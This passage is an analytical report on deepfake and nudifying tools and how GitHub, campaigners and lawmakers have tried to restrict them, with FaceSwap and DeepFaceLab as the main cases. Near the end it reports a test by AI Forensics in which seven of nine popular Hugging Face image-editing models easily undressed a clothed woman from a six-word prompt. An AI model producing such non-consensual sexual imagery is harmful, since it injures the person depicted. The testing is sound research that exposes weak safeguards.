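Other services let people make deepfakes without running the software themselves. Customers of nudifying sites upload a photograph of a clothed person and receive a fake nude. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) covers twenty of these sites as they stood in August 2024. The team reported in an article for USENIX, an association for computing researchers, that most of the sites paid people to bring in customers, with commissions of up to 50 per cent. Some also let outsiders build new nudifying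 sites using their systems.

People can also download image generators already adapted to a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted variants of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, and found 810 (7.3 per cent) labelled as targeting identifiable people. Only some uploaders advertise a sexual purpose, but others may hide it to stay within a site's rules. On Civitai, a site for sharing these models, users also offer rewards, called bounties, to anyone who will make what they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 bounties for deepfakes of women, 31 of men and one of a non-binary person. The researchers classed only 24 of the 321 as sexual, so the imbalance between women and men is clearer than what the buyers meant to do with the deepfakes.

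The change to tools that need only one photograph matters most for people who are not famous. Few private individuals have thousands of sharp, varied pictures of themselves online, which limits what anyone can do to them with FaceSwap. Actors and newscasters do, and the lists of people depicted on MrDeepFakes are full of them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the newer tools increasingly target private people, often at the same school or workplace as the person who makes the fake.

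## How GitHub and lawmakers have tried to restrict deepfake tools

FaceSwap's leaders cannot control how people use their code, but GitHub can refuse to host it and Google can refuse to list it. Both companies had restricted the project by 2022.

### Delisting and the login wall

The leaders whom Widder and colleagues interviewed said that Google removed the project from its search results and that GitHub required people to sign in to see the repository. They attributed both measures to press coverage that associated the project with NCII. GitHub accounts are free, so the login requirement could not keep out anyone looking for the code. It would have turned away people who were merely curious, as well as search engines, whose indexing programs don't sign in. The requirement may therefore have caused the delisting, although the leaders spoke of two separate measures.

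GitHub set conditions for lifting the wall. One leader worked with the company to delete pornographic pictures from the repository's issue threads, where users report bugs. People had posted the pictures before he took over. He also adopted a code of conduct for contributors. The leaders didn't date the two restrictions, but one said the project's public statements were a response to them. If he meant the manifesto, both restrictions were in place by about 2019, when the developers were already rewording it. A user of the program told Widder that without the statements, GitHub might have shut the project down.

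If the leaders' account is right, Google once treated a code repository more severely than it treated MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes. Ars Technica's *Largest deepfake porn site shuts down forever* (2025) reports that Google began to rank explicit deepfakes lower in its results, but refused to demote whole sites such as MrDeepFakes unless it received an unspecified "high volume" of removals.

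### The campaign against GitHub

In July 2019 GitHub removed several copies of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The app's creator had already withdrawn it after a public backlash. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* repeats Motherboard's description of the software as "specifically designed" to make such pictures without the women's consent. That purpose made DeepNude an easier case for removal than FaceSwap, which can replace a face in any footage, pornographic or not.

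Copies of DeepNude later reappeared on GitHub. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, publishes an annual "Dirty Dozen List" of organisations that it accuses of enabling sexual exploitation, and it listed GitHub in both 2023 and 2024. In *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), a letter to the heads of GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, NCOSE counted 68 nudifying repositories in February 2024, up from 54 the previous May. NCOSE called this a 20 per cent rise, but it is 26 per cent. The campaign's web page, *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, gives the same two numbers as results of a search for the word "deepnude", so some of those repositories may not have held working software. NCOSE's researchers also found DeepNude's original source code on GitHub, more than four years after the company had acted against it.

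In a letter dated 3 April 2024, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) named the three most popular repositories tagged "deepfakes": deepfakes/faceswap, DeepFaceLab and a copy of DeepNude. NCOSE wrote that people used all three to make non-consensual intimate imagery and that GitHub had banned or suspended them before. It gave no details, and in FaceSwap's case it may have meant GitHub's requirement that users log in to see the repository. On the web page, NCOSE called the three repositories "dedicated to" synthetic sexual material, which is wrong about FaceSwap. The letter offered little evidence against FaceSwap beyond the program's popularity. NCOSE had a stronger case against DeepFaceLab, whose repository linked to the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes. It noted that GitHub was among the ten sites that sent MrDeepFakes the most visitors.

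NCOSE asked GitHub to ban repositories dedicated to sexual deepfakes, nudifying or AI-generated pornography, including private ones, and to prevent people from copying them. It also asked for a ban on tools that collect pornographic pictures in bulk, proactive moderation, parental controls and age limits. Taken literally, the first request would not have applied to FaceSwap, because its developers didn't build it for any of those purposes, but it would have covered software for making pornography of consenting adults or of people who don't exist. NCOSE had reported repositories through GitHub's own form in November 2023 and said it had received only automated replies.

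The people NCOSE copied on the letter included Margaret Tucker, a public policy manager at GitHub. Later that year, Tucker, Coogan and Pace (2024) gave reasons for the company's caution in *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform*. Most programs rely on code that other people wrote, so removing one repository can break many others. They also described how GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in 2020 after a complaint from the recording industry. Developers protested, and GitHub restored the program. The company now puts every complaint of that kind through legal and technical review.

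The worry about broken programs hardly applies to FaceSwap, which people mostly run as a finished application, though it is reasonable for a small library that thousands of developers build on. The commentary's other main argument is that the same code can often serve both good and bad purposes, so a moderator has to look at the context. This argument fits FaceSwap better. Tucker and colleagues add that in copyright cases GitHub does not automatically disable forks when it disables the original. If it followed the same practice with deepfake tools, a ban on FaceSwap's main repository would leave thousands of copies on the site.

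### GitHub's rule of 2024

On 18 April 2024, eight days after NCOSE published its list, GitHub asked for comments on a new rule. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed banning projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of synthetic media for NCII or disinformation, as well as projects designed for those purposes. GitHub cited that year's elections and several prominent cases of NCII that had prompted state and federal bills. It modeled the rule on its malware policy, which lets security researchers share code that attackers could misuse but bans using GitHub to run an attack.

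NCOSE later claimed credit for the change, arguing in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that the timing was "highly unlikely to be a coincidence". The campaign may well have helped, but GitHub did not mention it, and the elections and the bills gave the company other reasons to act. GitHub had announced the proposal on its blog and taken public comments for 30 days, though NCOSE complained that it had made the change "quietly". NCOSE noticed the rule only in September, when the White House published a list of companies' voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse, including GitHub's.

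Many of the comments in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* were hostile. One person asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion, the free image generator, and said it would achieve little otherwise, because people commonly use Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes. Another found the wording vague, asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else", and wanted GitHub to act against the images instead of the tools. A third recalled reporting software for cheating in video games, which they considered purely harmful, and being told that GitHub would do nothing about it.

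A GitHub employee replied that general-purpose tools, including Stable Diffusion, would stay. Moderators would consider a project's context and how its developers described its intended use, and anyone who lost a repository could appeal. The employee expected the rule to "significantly limit" the supply of ready-made harmful tools to a mass audience. This addressed the worry about legitimate software, but it also meant that people could still make NCII with general-purpose tools, as the first commenter had argued.

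### Why DeepFaceLab had to change and FaceSwap did not

DeepFaceLab's developer, iperov, wrote in the discussion that GitHub would remove the repository in three days. iperov warned that such removals would drive deepfake research underground and leave nothing to train detectors on, and said that a new face-replacement method, originally meant for the public, would now go only to "VIP customers". GitHub's employee answered that the company did not want to remove this kind of research, but wanted "a few modifications" and could allow more time. From then on, projects could not link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

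GitHub's support staff told iperov to delete the links to MrDeepFakes. iperov objected that the links led only to the site's forum. That was a poor defence, because members used the forum to teach one another to make sexual deepfakes. The point about detectors is stronger, since Rössler and colleagues used FaceSwap's public code to build their collection of fakes. But GitHub was asking for the removal of links, which iperov could have done without changing the program.

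The rule took effect after the comment period closed on 20 May 2024, and GitHub has since rewritten it. By May 2026 the version published by GitHub covered sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and NCII. It mentioned large language models as well as other synthetic media tools, and it no longer mentioned disinformation. It also listed what moderators may consider. Applied to the two face-swapping programs, using what is known of DeepFaceLab from around the time of the dispute, the list gives this comparison:

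| Factor in GitHub's rule | FaceSwap | DeepFaceLab |
|---|---|---|
| How the developers configured it | Swaps faces in any footage | The same |
| README | Manifesto against changing faces without consent | Claim that more than 95% of deepfake videos come from the program |
| Marketing | "Deepfakes Software For All" | Popular YouTube channels that use it |
| Outside links | The project's own forum and Discord server | The MrDeepFakes forum |
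| Support | Leaders refuse to help with sexual material | Guides and answers on MrDeepFakes |

DeepFaceLab also had respectable users. Vice linked it to a Kendrick Lamar video and an advertisement for the Belgian Football Association. But its README was written with little care for consent. An undated copy on DagsHub, another code-sharing site, lists collecting pictures of any celebrity and sharing them with other users as a way to help the project.

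GitHub said nothing about FaceSwap in the discussion, so any explanation of why it stayed up is an inference. The manifesto probably helped, because moderators read the README, among other things. The absence of links to pornography sites probably helped more, because GitHub complained about links in DeepFaceLab's case and did not ask iperov to write an ethics statement.

Only the first row of the table concerns what the software can do, and the two programs are alike in that row. People can use FaceSwap to make NCII regardless of what is written in its README. But the rule can stop a popular repository from directing people to a forum full of instructions, which matters to beginners.

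NCOSE wrote in October 2024 that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab, but the repository was still there when Ars Technica looked in May 2025. It had been archived in November 2024, so people could read and copy it but no longer edit it. GitHub may have taken it offline temporarily. People had also copied the repository more than 8,000 times, so even a permanent removal would have come after the code had spread.

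Other hosts have had trouble enforcing similar rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, prohibits sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent. In July 2026, WIRED reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had tested nine of the site's most popular image-editing tools with a six-word request to make a clothed woman topless. Seven easily did so.

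The researchers then set up decoy tools that produced no pictures and recorded what people asked for. In one week they received more than 1,000 prompts and images. Of the prompts, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. None of the nine tools in the first test had been advertised as a nudifier. Most were described as general image editors, so a moderator who relied on descriptions would have had little reason to remove them.

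### Images, tools and hosts in the law

The first of the new laws, the US Take It Down Act, deals with images, as the commenter on GitHub had wanted. It became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including fakes made with AI, or to threaten to do so. The Act doesn't ban creating such images, although Ars Technica reported that it does. Sites that host users' material must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce this since May 2026.

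The Act does not cover FaceSwap itself, because a program is not an intimate image. A person who publishes a sexual deepfake made with the program can be prosecuted. The removal duty would matter to the project mainly if someone posted such pictures in its forum or issue threads, as people once did. The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so a blurry, unconvincing swap might not be covered, however much it harms the victim.

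WIRED reported in July 2026 that Britain and the European Union had both drawn up plans to ban nudifying apps by the end of the year. The prospect of legislation had already had some effect in Britain, where MrDeepFakes began blocking visitors after the government announced plans for a law against sexual deepfakes.

Lawmakers have the same difficulty as GitHub's moderators in deciding which programs to ban. Whether a ban on nudifiers covers FaceSwap depends on how they define a nudifier. FaceSwap can put a face on a body in existing footage but cannot undress anyone, so it would fall outside a definition limited to undressing, or one limited to software designed or sold for sexual fakes. A ban on any program capable of producing NCII would cover both FaceSwap and Photoshop. Leonie Oehmig of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies deepfake abuse, told WIRED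 that some apps are open about their purpose while others "look more innocent" and still let users undress people or swap their faces.

Bans on tools are easier to apply to companies that distribute apps than to volunteers. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that common search terms easily turned up nudifying apps in two app stores in March 2026 but no longer did by June. ISD concluded that both stores had acted. GitHub is the only comparable gatekeeper for FaceSwap.

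California's AI Transparency Act deals with labelling and covers all deepfakes, not only sexual ones. As passed in 2024, it requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the output. These companies must also require licensees to keep the marking function, and revoke the licence of any who remove it. FaceSwap almost certainly has too few users to be covered. But a 2025 amendment bars sites that offer generators for download from knowingly offering one that doesn't add such a mark, starting in January 2027. If FaceSwap counts as a generator, that rule would apply to GitHub.

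GitHub has joined a coalition asking California to amend the Act, which the coalition says conflicts with open-source licences. The conflict is real for a project like FaceSwap, because the GPL does not let developers revoke the licence of someone who removes a watermark.
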